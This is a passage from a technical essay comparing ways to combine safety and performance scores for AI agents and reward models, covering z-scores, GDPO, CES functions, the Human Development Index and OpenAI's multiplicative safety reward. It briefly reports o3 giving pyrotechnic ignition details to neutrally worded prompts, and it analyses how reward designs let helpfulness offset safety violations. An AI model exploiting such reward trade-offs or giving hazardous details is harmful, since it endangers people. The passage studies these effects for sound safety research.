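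Wolfert's example of two job offers shows that, without normalisation, the ranking can depend on the units. Job A scores 15 for growth opportunities and pays €50,000, while Job B scores 20 and pays €45,000. The weights are 0.6 for growth and 0.4 for salary. With salaries in euros, the weighted sums are 20,009 for A and 18,012 for B. With salaries in thousands of euros, they are 29 and 30, so the ranking reverses. With z-scores, B ranks first in either unit.

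The ranking reverses because the analyst changed the unit of salary by a factor of 1,000 but kept its weight at 0.4. With swing weights, the analyst would have adjusted the weight and the ranking would have stayed the same. The example therefore supports normalisation in general, without favouring z-scores.

The first premise is doubtful for many safety and performance criteria. Delay and the probability of harm both have a true zero, and halving either is a meaningful change. For such ratio scales, Ebert and Welsch show that a geometric mean can be meaningful, which contradicts the claim that every non-linear rule is invalid. Wolfert could reply that preferences about delay, unlike delay itself, have no true zero. That may be right for a subjective rating from 0 to 100, but a designer can limit the probability of harm without first converting it into such a rating.

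Other scores contain too little information to satisfy the premise. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers often train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method that uses only the ranks of these scores, on the grounds that their sizes have no inherent meaning. This may be too strict, since developers usually fit the reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores matches the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. But if only the order is reliable, z-scores are unreliable too, because stretching part of the scale changes them while preserving the order.

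Even if the first premise holds, the conclusion does not follow from invariance. Changing from euros to thousands of euros leaves the z-scores unchanged, so it leaves any function of them unchanged too. Choosing the option with the best worst z-score, for example, is a non-linear rule that is equally unaffected by changes of unit. Linearity comes from the third premise, which rules out non-linear aggregation. Wolfert argues that only linear operations preserve the ratios between differences. For the overall score, this means assuming a constant exchange rate between criteria, which a designer may want to reject.

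Invariance also does not require the unit to be the standard deviation. Wolfert compares z-scores with min–max scaling for three options that score (0, 0), (0, 100) and (100, 60) on two criteria weighted 0.3 and 0.7, where higher is better. Under min–max scaling the third option beats the second by 0.72 to 0.70, while under z-scores the second beats the third by 0.58 to 0.54. Neither ranking changes when he subtracts 50 from every score, so both methods are unaffected by the change of zero. He rejects min–max scaling because it lacks a common zero and often produces ties, but z-scores also produce ties in his examples.

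The main drawback of z-scores is that, with only two options, they ignore the size of the gap between them. On every criterion where the options differ, one gets 1 and the other gets −1, so Job B would still win if it paid one euro a year.

Wolfert's last comparison of means shows how this can affect safety. It scores four designs on quality, safety and reliability, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Using z-scores selects a design with scores of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.53 over one with 0.79, 0.93 and 0.56, although the selected design has the lowest safety and reliability of the four. Quality varies only from 0.77 to 0.87, so dividing by its small standard deviation magnifies the differences in quality. The effect is the same as weighting the original scores by about 0.71, 0.12 and 0.17.

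Wolfert would accept the dependence on the menu, since he holds that preferences exist only in comparisons and always depend on context. That view is coherent for a committee choosing once among fixed proposals, but much less suitable for an agent that must apply one safety standard to thousands of different menus.

If every criterion is measured on an interval scale, where the zero and unit are arbitrary, a fixed rule can follow only one criterion. Z-scores avoid this by taking the zero and unit from the set of options being compared. The alternative is to take them from people's judgements, as swing weights do.

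### Normalised rewards in language-model training

Z-scores are already common in language model training. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each a reward. Each answer's advantage is the z-score of its reward within the group, which is the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

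Developers with several rewards have usually added them and then normalised the sum. This gives an answer the advantage

A = Σ wᵢσᵢzᵢ / σ_sum,

where zᵢ is its z-score on reward i, σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward in the group and σ_sum is that of the weighted sum. The effective weight of a reward is thus wᵢσᵢ, and a reward that varies more counts for more. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identified this bias towards high-variance rewards and corrected it by reweighting rewards according to their variance.

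*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) normalises each reward within the group before computing their weighted sum. It then rescales the total across the training batch so that it does not grow with the number of rewards.

The GDPO paper illustrates the difference with two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the first answer gets 0 on both rewards. If the second gets 1 on only one of them, the totals are 0 and 1, and normalising them gives advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. (The size is 0.7071 rather than 1 because the standard deviation formula divides by n − 1.) If the second answer gets 1 on both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same, so the second success adds nothing to the training signal. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so a reward on which the answers tie contributes 0, and each reward on which they differ contributes ±0.7071. The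 advantages before the batch rescaling are then ±0.7071 for one success and ±1.4142 for two.

A second example in the paper is less convincing. Of three answers, the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other, so each has a total of 1. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. The normalised values of each reward are non-zero, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when GDPO adds them.

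*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captions, proves a related result for continuous rewards. If training normalises only the sum, it cannot distinguish answers with the same total. This follows from adding rewards, and a designer who has chosen the weights carefully may want equal totals to count equally. In such cases, GDPO changes how much of one reward is needed to offset a loss in another.

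The running example shows how large this change can be. If A, B and C were three sampled answers, normalising the sum of their achievements would give advantages of −0.91, −0.16 and 1.07, which would strongly favour C. Normalising each achievement first gives 0.011, −0.022 and 0.011 before the batch rescaling, so A and C are almost equal. The totals differ by at most 0.08, but dividing by their standard deviation magnifies these differences. The standard deviation is only 0.04 because safety and performance move in opposite directions. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a general fault of normalising the sum, because conflicting rewards can shrink the denominator towards zero and amplify noise.

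Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. The table gives some of their results as percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition. "Too long" means more than 4,000 tokens (pieces of text).

| Test and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
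| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Codecontests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| | Too long | 83.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO led to fewer overlong answers in all fifteen comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four. On AIME, all three models were still less accurate than before training, so GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy from shorter answers but did not eliminate it.

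It is also unclear whether lost distinctions explain the gap. GRPO does distinguish one success from two when it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but that version never produced the correct format in the tool-use test.

In a later experiment, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026, *Two is better than one*) compared normalising each reward before summing with normalising only the sum. They kept everything else fixed and trained a small model on two rewards that need no correct answers. One measures how many of the sampled answers agree, and the other measures the model's confidence in its own text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, normalising each reward first gave a peak accuracy of 73.0 per cent, against 69.4 per cent for normalising the sum. After 280 training steps, the figures were 67.2 and 46.5 per cent. When the team normalised only the sum, the confidence reward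 influenced training 10 to 20 times as much as the agreement reward, although the weights were equal. This fits the formula above, in which the standard deviations act as hidden weights.

On one image-caption benchmark, Ye and colleagues report a score of 52.0 when each reward is normalised separately and 38.0 when only their sum is normalised, which is worse than the model's 43.3 before training. *CorrGRPO* (2026), a follow-up that adjusts the final scaling for correlations between rewards, claims compatibility with GDPO but not a general improvement over it.

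These results show that separate normalisation often improves training, but not whether it gives safety the right priority. GDPO has the same weakness as z-scores on any menu. If two sampled answers have safety scores of 0.990 and 0.991, their normalised scores are as far apart as those of a safe and a dangerous answer. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, lists as a limitation that GDPO would treat safety as just one of five normalised rewards.

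Weights may also fail to set priorities after normalisation. In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to keep answers short within about 100 steps, long before they learned to solve more problems. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The weight determines how strongly training favours a reward, but how much the model's behaviour changes also depends on how easy that reward is to obtain.

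Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this change raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above its level before training, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Under this condition, lowering the weight on length steadily increased that share, as the designer would expect.

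## CES aggregation: limiting how far one loss can offset another

To limit the trades that a weighted sum allows, Heitzig suggested a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It takes a weighted power mean of the achievements gᵢ = 1 − Lᵢ and turns the result back into a loss:

L = 1 − (Σ bᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weights bᵢ are positive and sum to one. The exponent ρ sets how easily one achievement can replace another. It is unrelated to the performance index for unknown weights, which uses the same letter. G is the combined achievement, 1 − L. If an action has the same loss on every criterion, its combined loss equals that loss, so B's combined loss is 0.36 for any ρ.

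The formula comes from production theory, where it describes how much a firm can make from inputs such as labour and capital. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) traces its introduction into economics to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow, but also treats it as a case of multiple discovery. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey, 2019) credits a 1954 version to Dickinson. The designer of an agent can ask how much speed makes up for a side effect, much as a firm needs to know how much extra machinery would make up for losing a worker.

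### An exchange rate that depends on the balance

Differentiating G shows that a small rise in gᵢ raises it by bᵢ(G/gᵢ)^(1−ρ) per unit. Dividing this expression for safety by the one for performance gives the amount of performance that the agent would give up for one more unit of safety:

exchange rate = (b₁/b₂)(g₂/g₁)^(1−ρ).

When ρ is 1, the last factor equals 1 and the rate is b₁/b₂, as in a weighted sum. When ρ is below 1, safety becomes more valuable the further it falls behind performance.

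The elasticity of substitution measures how strong this effect is. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* attributes the concept to John Hicks (1932) and Joan Robinson (1933), who introduced it independently. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that goes with a one per cent change in the exchange rate between them. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

ln(exchange rate) = ln(b₁/b₂) + (1 − ρ) ln(g₂/g₁).

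A one per cent rise in g₂/g₁ therefore raises the exchange rate by 1 − ρ per cent. The elasticity of substitution is the reciprocal, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is the same at every point, which is why the function is called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, points out that 1/σ also measures aversion to inequality, which here means inequality between the criteria rather than between people.

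A CES function protects whichever criterion is behind, whether that is safety or performance. At C, where performance is 2.8 times as high as safety, an agent with equal weights and ρ = −1 would trade performance for safety at a rate of 7.84 units to one, for very small changes. At A, where safety is well ahead, the same agent would give up safety for performance at a rate of about ten to one.

### From the weighted sum to the largest loss

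The table shows the combined losses, with equal weights, for four values of ρ that give familiar rules. The last column shows how many units of performance one unit of safety is worth at C.

| ρ | σ | Mean of the achievements | A | B | C | Choice | Exchange rate at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | Arithmetic | 0.375 | 0.360 | 0.335 | C | 1 |
| → 0 | 1 | Geometric | 0.466 | 0.360 | 0.414 | B | 2.8 |
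| −1 | 0.5 | Harmonic | 0.544 | 0.360 | 0.484 | B | 7.84 |
| → −∞ | 0 | Minimum | 0.700 | 0.360 | 0.650 | B | unlimited |

The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but it approaches the weighted geometric mean as ρ approaches 0. For small ρ, gᵢ^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln gᵢ, so the weighted sum is close to 1 + ρ Σ bᵢ ln gᵢ. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives, in the limit, the exponential of Σ bᵢ ln gᵢ. At ρ = −1 the formula averages the reciprocals of the achievements and inverts the result. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the term with the lowest achievement outgrows all the others, so the combined loss approaches the largest single loss.

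The choice moves from C to B when ρ falls below about 0.68, where σ is still about 3. This small departure from addition is enough because B lies only just behind the line between A and C. If B were further behind the line, ρ would have to be lower. But a designer can always find an exponent and weights that select a given undominated action whose achievements are all above zero, which is not always possible with a weighted sum.

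With equal weights, an action with perfect performance could tie with B despite a safety loss as high as 0.72 at ρ = 1, 0.59 under the geometric mean, 0.53 under the harmonic mean and 0.36 under the minimum. For any ρ below zero, performance could offset only a limited safety loss even if performance had no upper limit. Under the harmonic mean with equal weights, for example, G is always less than twice the safety achievement.

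Heitzig and Potham's measure of group power, described earlier, has this property because it ranks groups exactly as an unweighted CES function with ρ = −ξ does, if a person with I bits of power has an achievement of 2^I.

An exponent above 1 has the opposite effect. The factor (g₂/g₁)^(1−ρ) then falls as safety falls behind, so the agent accepts a smaller and smaller performance gain for each further unit of safety it gives up. At ρ = 2 with equal weights, an action with achievements of 1 and 0 has a combined achievement of 0.71, which beats an action with 0.70 on both. In the running example, C would have a combined achievement of 0.74, A 0.70 and B 0.64. As ρ rises further, the combined achievement approaches the higher of the two achievements. A designer who wants to limit trade-offs should therefore keep ρ below 1.

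*On non-Pareto efficiency* (Kaliszewski, 2024) reports that when two options tie at one exponent under equal weights, the more balanced option wins at any lower exponent. The ranking still respects dominance at every finite exponent when all achievements are positive, because raising any achievement raises G.

### What the formula assumes

Preferential independence (also called separability) and homogeneity single out this family of functions. If preferential independence holds, higher achievements are always better, and there are at least three criteria, Debreu's theorem gives a sum of functions vᵢ(gᵢ) that represents the ranking. Homogeneity means that multiplying all achievements by the same factor multiplies G by that factor, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Each vᵢ must then be a multiple of gᵢ raised to the same power, or each must be a multiple of log gᵢ. If equal achievements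 must also combine to their common value, the result is the weighted power mean.

A CES function is therefore a special case of the curved additive functions discussed under weighted sums. On a given menu, an agent would choose the same action if it skipped the outer power 1/ρ and maximised Σ bᵢgᵢ^ρ for a positive ρ, or minimised it for a negative one. The outer power matters only when something depends on the size of the combined loss and not just on how it ranks the actions, as in a softmin or an average over chance outcomes.

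Separability fails for backup safeguards here too, and a low exponent makes the error worse. In the earlier example, the less safe pair has achievements of 0.80 and 0.80, and the safer pair has 0.99 and 0.40. The less safe pair scores higher under an arithmetic mean, by 0.80 to 0.70, and its lead grows to 0.80 to 0.63 under a geometric mean and 0.80 to 0.40 under the minimum. Limiting substitution gives more weight to the weaker safeguard in each pair, even though backups protect people as long as one of them holds.

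The chain analogy fits when the failure of either safeguard causes harm. If the failures are independent and each achievement is the probability that a safeguard works, the probability of avoiding harm is the product of the two achievements. A geometric mean with equal weights is the square root of this product, so it ranks pairs of achievements by their probability of avoiding harm.

Homogeneity is harder to defend for safety. It makes the exchange rate depend only on the ratio of the achievements, so with equal weights a unit of safety is worth one unit of performance both at (0.9, 0.9), where the action does almost no harm, and at (0.1, 0.1), where it may be close to a disaster. Many designers would want safety to become more valuable as it falls, even if performance falls just as far. They could apply a nonlinear function to the safety loss before combining it with performance, but the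 aggregate would then no longer be homogeneous in the original achievements.

### Weights that change their meaning

When ρ is below 1, the ratio of the weights equals the exchange rate only where the achievements are equal. Suppose an action has a safety achievement of 0.8 and a performance achievement of 0.4, and the designer wants one unit of safety to be worth two units of performance at that point. The safety weight b₁ then has to be 0.67 at ρ = 1, 0.80 at ρ = 0, 0.89 at ρ = −1 and 0.97 at ρ = −3.

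In a more extreme example from Embrey, a goldsmith uses 100 grams of gold for each month of skilled labour and spends equal amounts on the two. With gold in grams, the weight on gold must be 1/101 at ρ = 1 and 100/101 at ρ = −1. With gold in tonnes, the weights are 10,000/10,001 and 1/10,001. The weight equals the true share of one half in either unit only when ρ approaches 0. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, make the related point that weights determine trade-offs only together with the scaling and aggregation of the criteria.

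Embrey's remedy is to divide each input by a reference level Θᵢ before combining them:

G = (Σ γᵢ(gᵢ/Θᵢ)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The exchange rate at the reference point is then (γ₁/γ₂)(Θ₂/Θ₁), whatever the value of ρ. For the designer above, with reference levels of 0.8 and 0.4, γ₁ is 0.8 at every exponent. The designer can first set the exchange rate at a typical action and then decide how quickly it should change elsewhere. Without explicit reference levels, the formula's reference point is an achievement of 1 on every criterion.

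If the designer lowers ρ without changing the weights, the agent may become less safe. Suppose b₁ is 0.9, giving safety nine times the weight of performance. The agent chooses A under the weighted sum, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean. But when ρ falls below about −2.5, A's slow performance counts for so much that the agent switches to B, and its safety loss rises from 0.05 to 0.36. In the limit as ρ → −∞, the weights have no effect.

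A designer can estimate ρ by asking people how much performance they would trade for safety at two points. Suppose they would give up one unit of performance for a unit of safety when the two achievements are equal, and three units when performance is twice as high as safety. Then 2^(1−ρ) = 3, so ρ is about −0.6. They should then give up nine units when performance is four times as high as safety. If their answer is far from nine, a CES function doesn't describe their preferences.

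### Zeros and the worst criterion

For ρ ≤ 0, an action with zero achievement on any criterion has a combined loss of 1, however well it does on the others. For ρ between 0 and 1, achievement on other criteria can partly offset a zero. For example, at ρ = 0.5 with equal weights, an action with zero safety achievement and perfect performance has a combined achievement of 0.25.

Under min–max scaling, the agent vetoes the worst action on each criterion. In the running example, this rules out A and C, leaving only B. The remaining action may not be a sensible compromise. If the agent could choose only among A, C and an action with losses of 0.64 for safety and 0.69 for performance, it would choose the last, even though that action is nearly the worst on both criteria. If it had only two actions and neither dominated the other, it would veto both.

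Fixed reference points avoid this, but the designer has to decide what a zero means. Fleurbaey argues that with ρ ≤ 0 the zero should be a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters any more. This suits safety, where the designer may want a veto on catastrophic actions. It suits performance much less, because doing nothing is often the safest option, and if its performance achievement is zero, the agent ranks it no higher than a disaster.

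The designer could instead give inaction a small positive performance achievement, but the agent's choice may then depend on that number. Suppose the only alternative to doing nothing is a fast, harmful action with achievements of 0.15 for safety and 0.95 for performance. If inaction has a safety achievement of 1, an agent using a geometric mean with equal weights does nothing when inaction's performance achievement is 0.2, but takes the harmful action when it is 0.1.

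*Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) criticises the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) for a similar fix. The UNDP's Gender Inequality Index contains a geometric mean, so the UNDP recorded the share of women in parliament as 0.1 per cent in countries that had none. Anand asks why it did not use 0.01 or 0.001 per cent, since the mean is highly sensitive to the value chosen.

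Fleurbaey shows that the geometric mean is the most difficult case, so lowering ρ further does not keep making the function more sensitive near zero. As an achievement approaches zero, the effect per unit of improvement grows without limit under a geometric mean, but never exceeds 2 under a harmonic mean with two equal weights.

Very low exponents are also flawed because they discard information about every criterion except the worst. For example, A has a safety loss of 0.05 and a performance loss of 0.70, while another action has a loss of 0.69 on both. Under the minimum rule, the agent chooses the second action because its worst loss is slightly lower, accepting a large increase in harm to save a trivial amount of time. With equal weights, this happens only when ρ is below about −21, so a moderate exponent avoids it.

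In Kaliszewski's comparison of country rankings, Switzerland ranks first on the UN's Human Development Index for 2022, with scores of 0.984 for life expectancy, 0.920 for education and 0.983 for income. The United Kingdom ranks eighteenth, with 0.935, 0.928 and 0.924. If only the lowest score counts, Switzerland falls to eighth place and the United Kingdom rises to seventh. A difference of 0.003 between their lowest scores outweighs gaps of 0.05 in life expectancy and 0.06 in income.

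### Nested functions

A CES function has the same elasticity of substitution between every pair of criteria. However, an agent may have two measures of minor side effects, such as noise and energy use, that its designer is willing to trade against each other but not against delay. A nested CES function allows for this by using an inner function to combine the side effects into one safety achievement, and an outer function with a different exponent to combine that with performance.

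Suppose the two side-effect achievements are 0.9 and 0.3, and the performance achievement is 0.6. An inner arithmetic mean gives a safety achievement of 0.6, and an outer harmonic mean gives 0.6 overall. A single harmonic mean with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 gives 0.51, because it also penalises the imbalance between noise and energy use.

Nesting also relaxes separability. When the two exponents differ, the delay the agent accepts to reduce noise depends on how much energy it uses. A single CES function does not allow this dependence.

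Grouping the criteria adds an exponent for each group and requires the designer to decide which criteria belong together. Economists can compare different groupings using data on how firms responded to price changes. The designer of a new agent rarely has such data and has to rely on stated preferences.

### The Human Development Index

The UNDP's Human Development Index (HDI) is a public example of changing ρ. It combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income per person. The UNDP converts each into an index between fixed lower and upper bounds, with income on a logarithmic scale. In 2010 it switched from the arithmetic mean of the three indices (ρ = 1) to the geometric mean (ρ = 0) to stop a high score on one component from fully making up for a low score on another.

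Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out the value the new formula implied for a longer life by calculating how much extra annual income per person would keep a country's HDI constant if its life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, so a policy that reduced life expectancy there by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would have raised the country's HDI. The amount was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's average income was only 460 times the poorest's.

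The exchange rate explains the figure. Under the geometric mean, a one per cent rise in one index makes up for a one per cent fall in another. An extra year of life therefore has the following value as a share of income:

ln(Y/Y_min)/(E − E_min),

where Y is income, E is life expectancy, and the other two terms are the lower bounds. Anand gives these bounds as $163 and 20 years, and Zimbabwe's income as $176. The logarithm is then only 0.077. With a life expectancy of about 47 years, dividing by 27 gives 0.28 per cent of income, or about $0.50.

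The same data show how the value depends on the exponent. The calculation below keeps the 2010 bounds and changes only ρ.

| ρ | Value of one more year of life in Zimbabwe, in annual income per person |
|---|---|
| 1 | $18 |
| 0.5 | $3 |
| 0 | $0.50 |
| −1 | $0.01 |

The function gives priority to whatever is furthest behind, as its designers intended. In Zimbabwe that was income, partly because of the choice of zero. The lower bound of $163 was Zimbabwe's own income in 2008, so the country stood almost exactly at the level where the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other dimensions. According to Anand, Ravallion also calculated that Zimbabweans would have to live 154 years for their country to match the next lowest HDI if nothing else changed.

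Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for the UNDP office that produces the index. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, not welfare, so the exchange rates do not put a value on life. In his view, they show that extra income adds very little to people's capabilities in rich countries. A longer reply on PelicanWeb adds that exchange rates automatically differ greatly once a low score in one area matters more than a low score in another.

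Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that this defence was contradictory, because the UNDP had changed the formula over its objections to the old trade-offs and so could hardly call the new ones irrelevant. This answer is convincing, since perfect substitution is itself a claim about trade-offs. It applies even more clearly to an agent, which would act on the exchange rate whatever its designer called the index.

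Rodríguez also noted that the new formula barely changed the overall results. Average HDI in sub-Saharan Africa was 62.3 per cent of the world figure, compared with 64.1 per cent under the old formula. Ravallion disputed this and found sizeable downward revisions for countries with a low HDI. But even if Rodríguez is right, the exchange rate can change greatly while scores hardly move. In Zimbabwe, it fell by a factor of about 36. A designer who tests a new exponent only by checking whether familiar options keep their scores could miss such a change.

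A different objection, from Anand, is that the geometric mean conflicts with the equal value of human lives, because an extra year of life adds less to a poor country's HDI than to a rich country's. Fleurbaey replies that a year lived in better conditions really does add more to a person's well-being, and that the greater claim of poor countries should be recognized later, by giving the lowest scores more weight when combining countries' scores into an assessment of the world. The UNDP publishes the scores but no such assessment.

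This answers Anand's comparison between countries, but not Ravallion's example of a year of life against 52 cents within a single country. Fleurbaey addresses that example by arguing that if people are so poor that life is hardly worth living, extra years are of little use to them until their income rises. This argument holds only if life is hardly worth living at an income of $163, but the UNDP's bound was simply the lowest income on record.

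Ravallion preferred an index by Satya Chakravarty to a return to full substitution. Chakravarty's index raises each component to a power between 0 and 1 before averaging, so it ranks countries as a CES function with that exponent would. This limits substitution without letting a zero in one component make the whole index zero. The table above shows the effect of an exponent of 0.5 with the other settings unchanged. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. Anand would return to the arithmetic mean, partly because it shows how much each component contributes to the total.

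The problem is smaller for countries further from the lower bound. *A Simple Measure of Human Development* (Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov, 2018) used the 2016 version of the index, which was still a geometric mean, and found that an extra year of life was worth 6.2 per cent of income in Haiti, 6.3 per cent in Senegal, 8.6 per cent in Italy and 9.3 per cent in Austria. Under the arithmetic formula of 2005, it was worth about 10 per cent everywhere. The geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life by less than half in these four countries, whereas in Zimbabwe it removed almost all of it.

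## Products and soft minimums in trained systems

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-5, which uses a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. Multiplying the scores limits trade-offs between them. The reward depends on what the response contains, whereas earlier models such as o3 learned to assess the user's request and then either answer or refuse. This made the earlier models sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture when the question sounded neutral, but refused when a request for the same information sounded suspicious.

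### Helpfulness times safety

For each response, the reward is

r = h × s.

The safety score s is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, is high if the response does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for instance by explaining a refusal and suggesting safer alternatives.

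The equal-weight geometric mean is the square root of h × s, so the product ranks single responses in the same order and would also select B in the running example.

The product and the geometric mean can rank models differently once training averages the reward over many responses. Suppose one model gives a perfect response half of the time and a fully helpful but severely unsafe one, with a safety score of 0, the other half. Another model always scores 0.7 on both criteria. The first model has the higher average product (0.50 versus 0.49), but the second has the higher average geometric mean (0.70 versus 0.50).

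Yuan and colleagues state that their training aims to "maximize helpfulness while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores does not enforce strict adherence. If the best fully compliant response has a helpfulness score of only 0.4, its reward is lower than the 0.5 given to a response with a safety score of 0.5 and perfect helpfulness. The product rules out trade-offs only when the safety score is zero.

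How often a violation gets the highest reward therefore depends on how well the compliant alternatives score. If a refusal with good suggestions has a helpfulness score of 0.9, even a perfectly helpful violation needs a safety score above 0.9 to beat it. Giving credit for indirect help protects safety and makes refusals more useful. Without it, a bare refusal with a helpfulness score of zero would earn no more reward than a severe violation.

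### What OpenAI's comparison found

The team tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, the models had the same architecture and all the same training data except the safety data. One learned to refuse, and the other received safe-completion training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model answered every prompt four times.

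An automated grader labelled each response safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The team also sorted the prompts by the user's apparent intent. "Dual-use" prompts have no clear intent and could serve harmless or harmful ends. The table compares the safe-completion model in each pair with the other model.

| Intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: safety | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: helpfulness |
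|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | similar | slightly higher | higher | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | higher |
| Malicious | similar | more than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | much higher |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were also less severe than o3's. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

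Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. They rated 90 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's responses as safe, against 85 per cent for o3, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 32 per cent.

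Part of the gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes from the automated grader's scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 by definition and a refusal that adds safety advice scores 2. The human comparisons are better evidence that people prefer the new responses.

These results do not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. Even in the controlled pair, the models differed in both their reward and the examples they learned from before reinforcement learning. The safe-completion model's examples showed it when to answer directly, when to give only general guidance and when to refuse with alternatives. The comparison also did not include a model trained on a weighted sum of the same two scores. The results support training models on the safety of their responses, but a sum might have worked as well as a product.

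One result does fit a product reward. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the controlled safe-completion model violated the policy slightly more often than the refusal-trained one, but Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. A reward that lets helpfulness make up for minor violations would have this effect, although the models' different training examples could also explain it.

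### When a sum is stricter than a product

A product also requires non-negative terms. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a robot whose whole reward is multiplied by 1 − δ when it violates a constraint. If penalties for power use made the reward for a step −2, a violation with δ = 0.5 would raise it to −1, so the robot would gain by breaking the constraint. The paper therefore requires every reward term to be non-negative.

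Weighted sums remain common in safety training, and some are stricter than OpenAI's product. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that can ask clarifying questions before they answer. Efficiency terms in earlier reward designs discouraged such questions on risky requests. The new reward adds terms for safety, helpfulness and efficiency, subtracts one for needless refusals, and gives safety the dominant weight. Because the safety score is either 0 or 1, a designer can set its weight above the largest difference the other terms could make together, so that no unsafe response scores higher than a safe one.

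*SafeSearch* (2025) gets a similar effect for search agents by giving unsafe final answers a negative score and scoring safe ones higher the more helpful they are. A binary label penalizes slight and severe violations equally, so training doesn't encourage the model to make its failures milder. OpenAI's graded score does encourage this, but some violations can then earn more reward than complying would.

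*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, combines the two approaches. If an agent breaks a non-negotiable rule on one dimension, its score on that dimension drops to a penalty value. But the reward is still a weighted average over all dimensions, so high scores on the others can offset the penalty unless it is large enough.

### Soft maximin in small worlds

Researchers had tested limits on trade-offs in much simpler agents several years earlier. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, looked for a compromise between adding objectives and attending only to the worst one. Their most successful function, called SFELLA, transforms the value x of each objective before adding the results:

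f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Raising an objective from −2 to −1 adds 4.67 to the total, while raising one from 1 to 2 adds only 0.41. The agent therefore gives priority to objectives that are going badly. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so a large enough gain on one objective can still make up for any loss on the other. If both objectives start at zero, offsetting a fall to −2 on one takes a rise to about 594 on the other.

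The team also tested a function that uses 1 − e^(−x) for both positive and negative values. Since this never exceeds 1, no gain on one objective can make up for a fall from zero to below about −0.69 on another. Heitzig and Potham's formula for group power, which also adds exponentials, imposes the same kind of limit.

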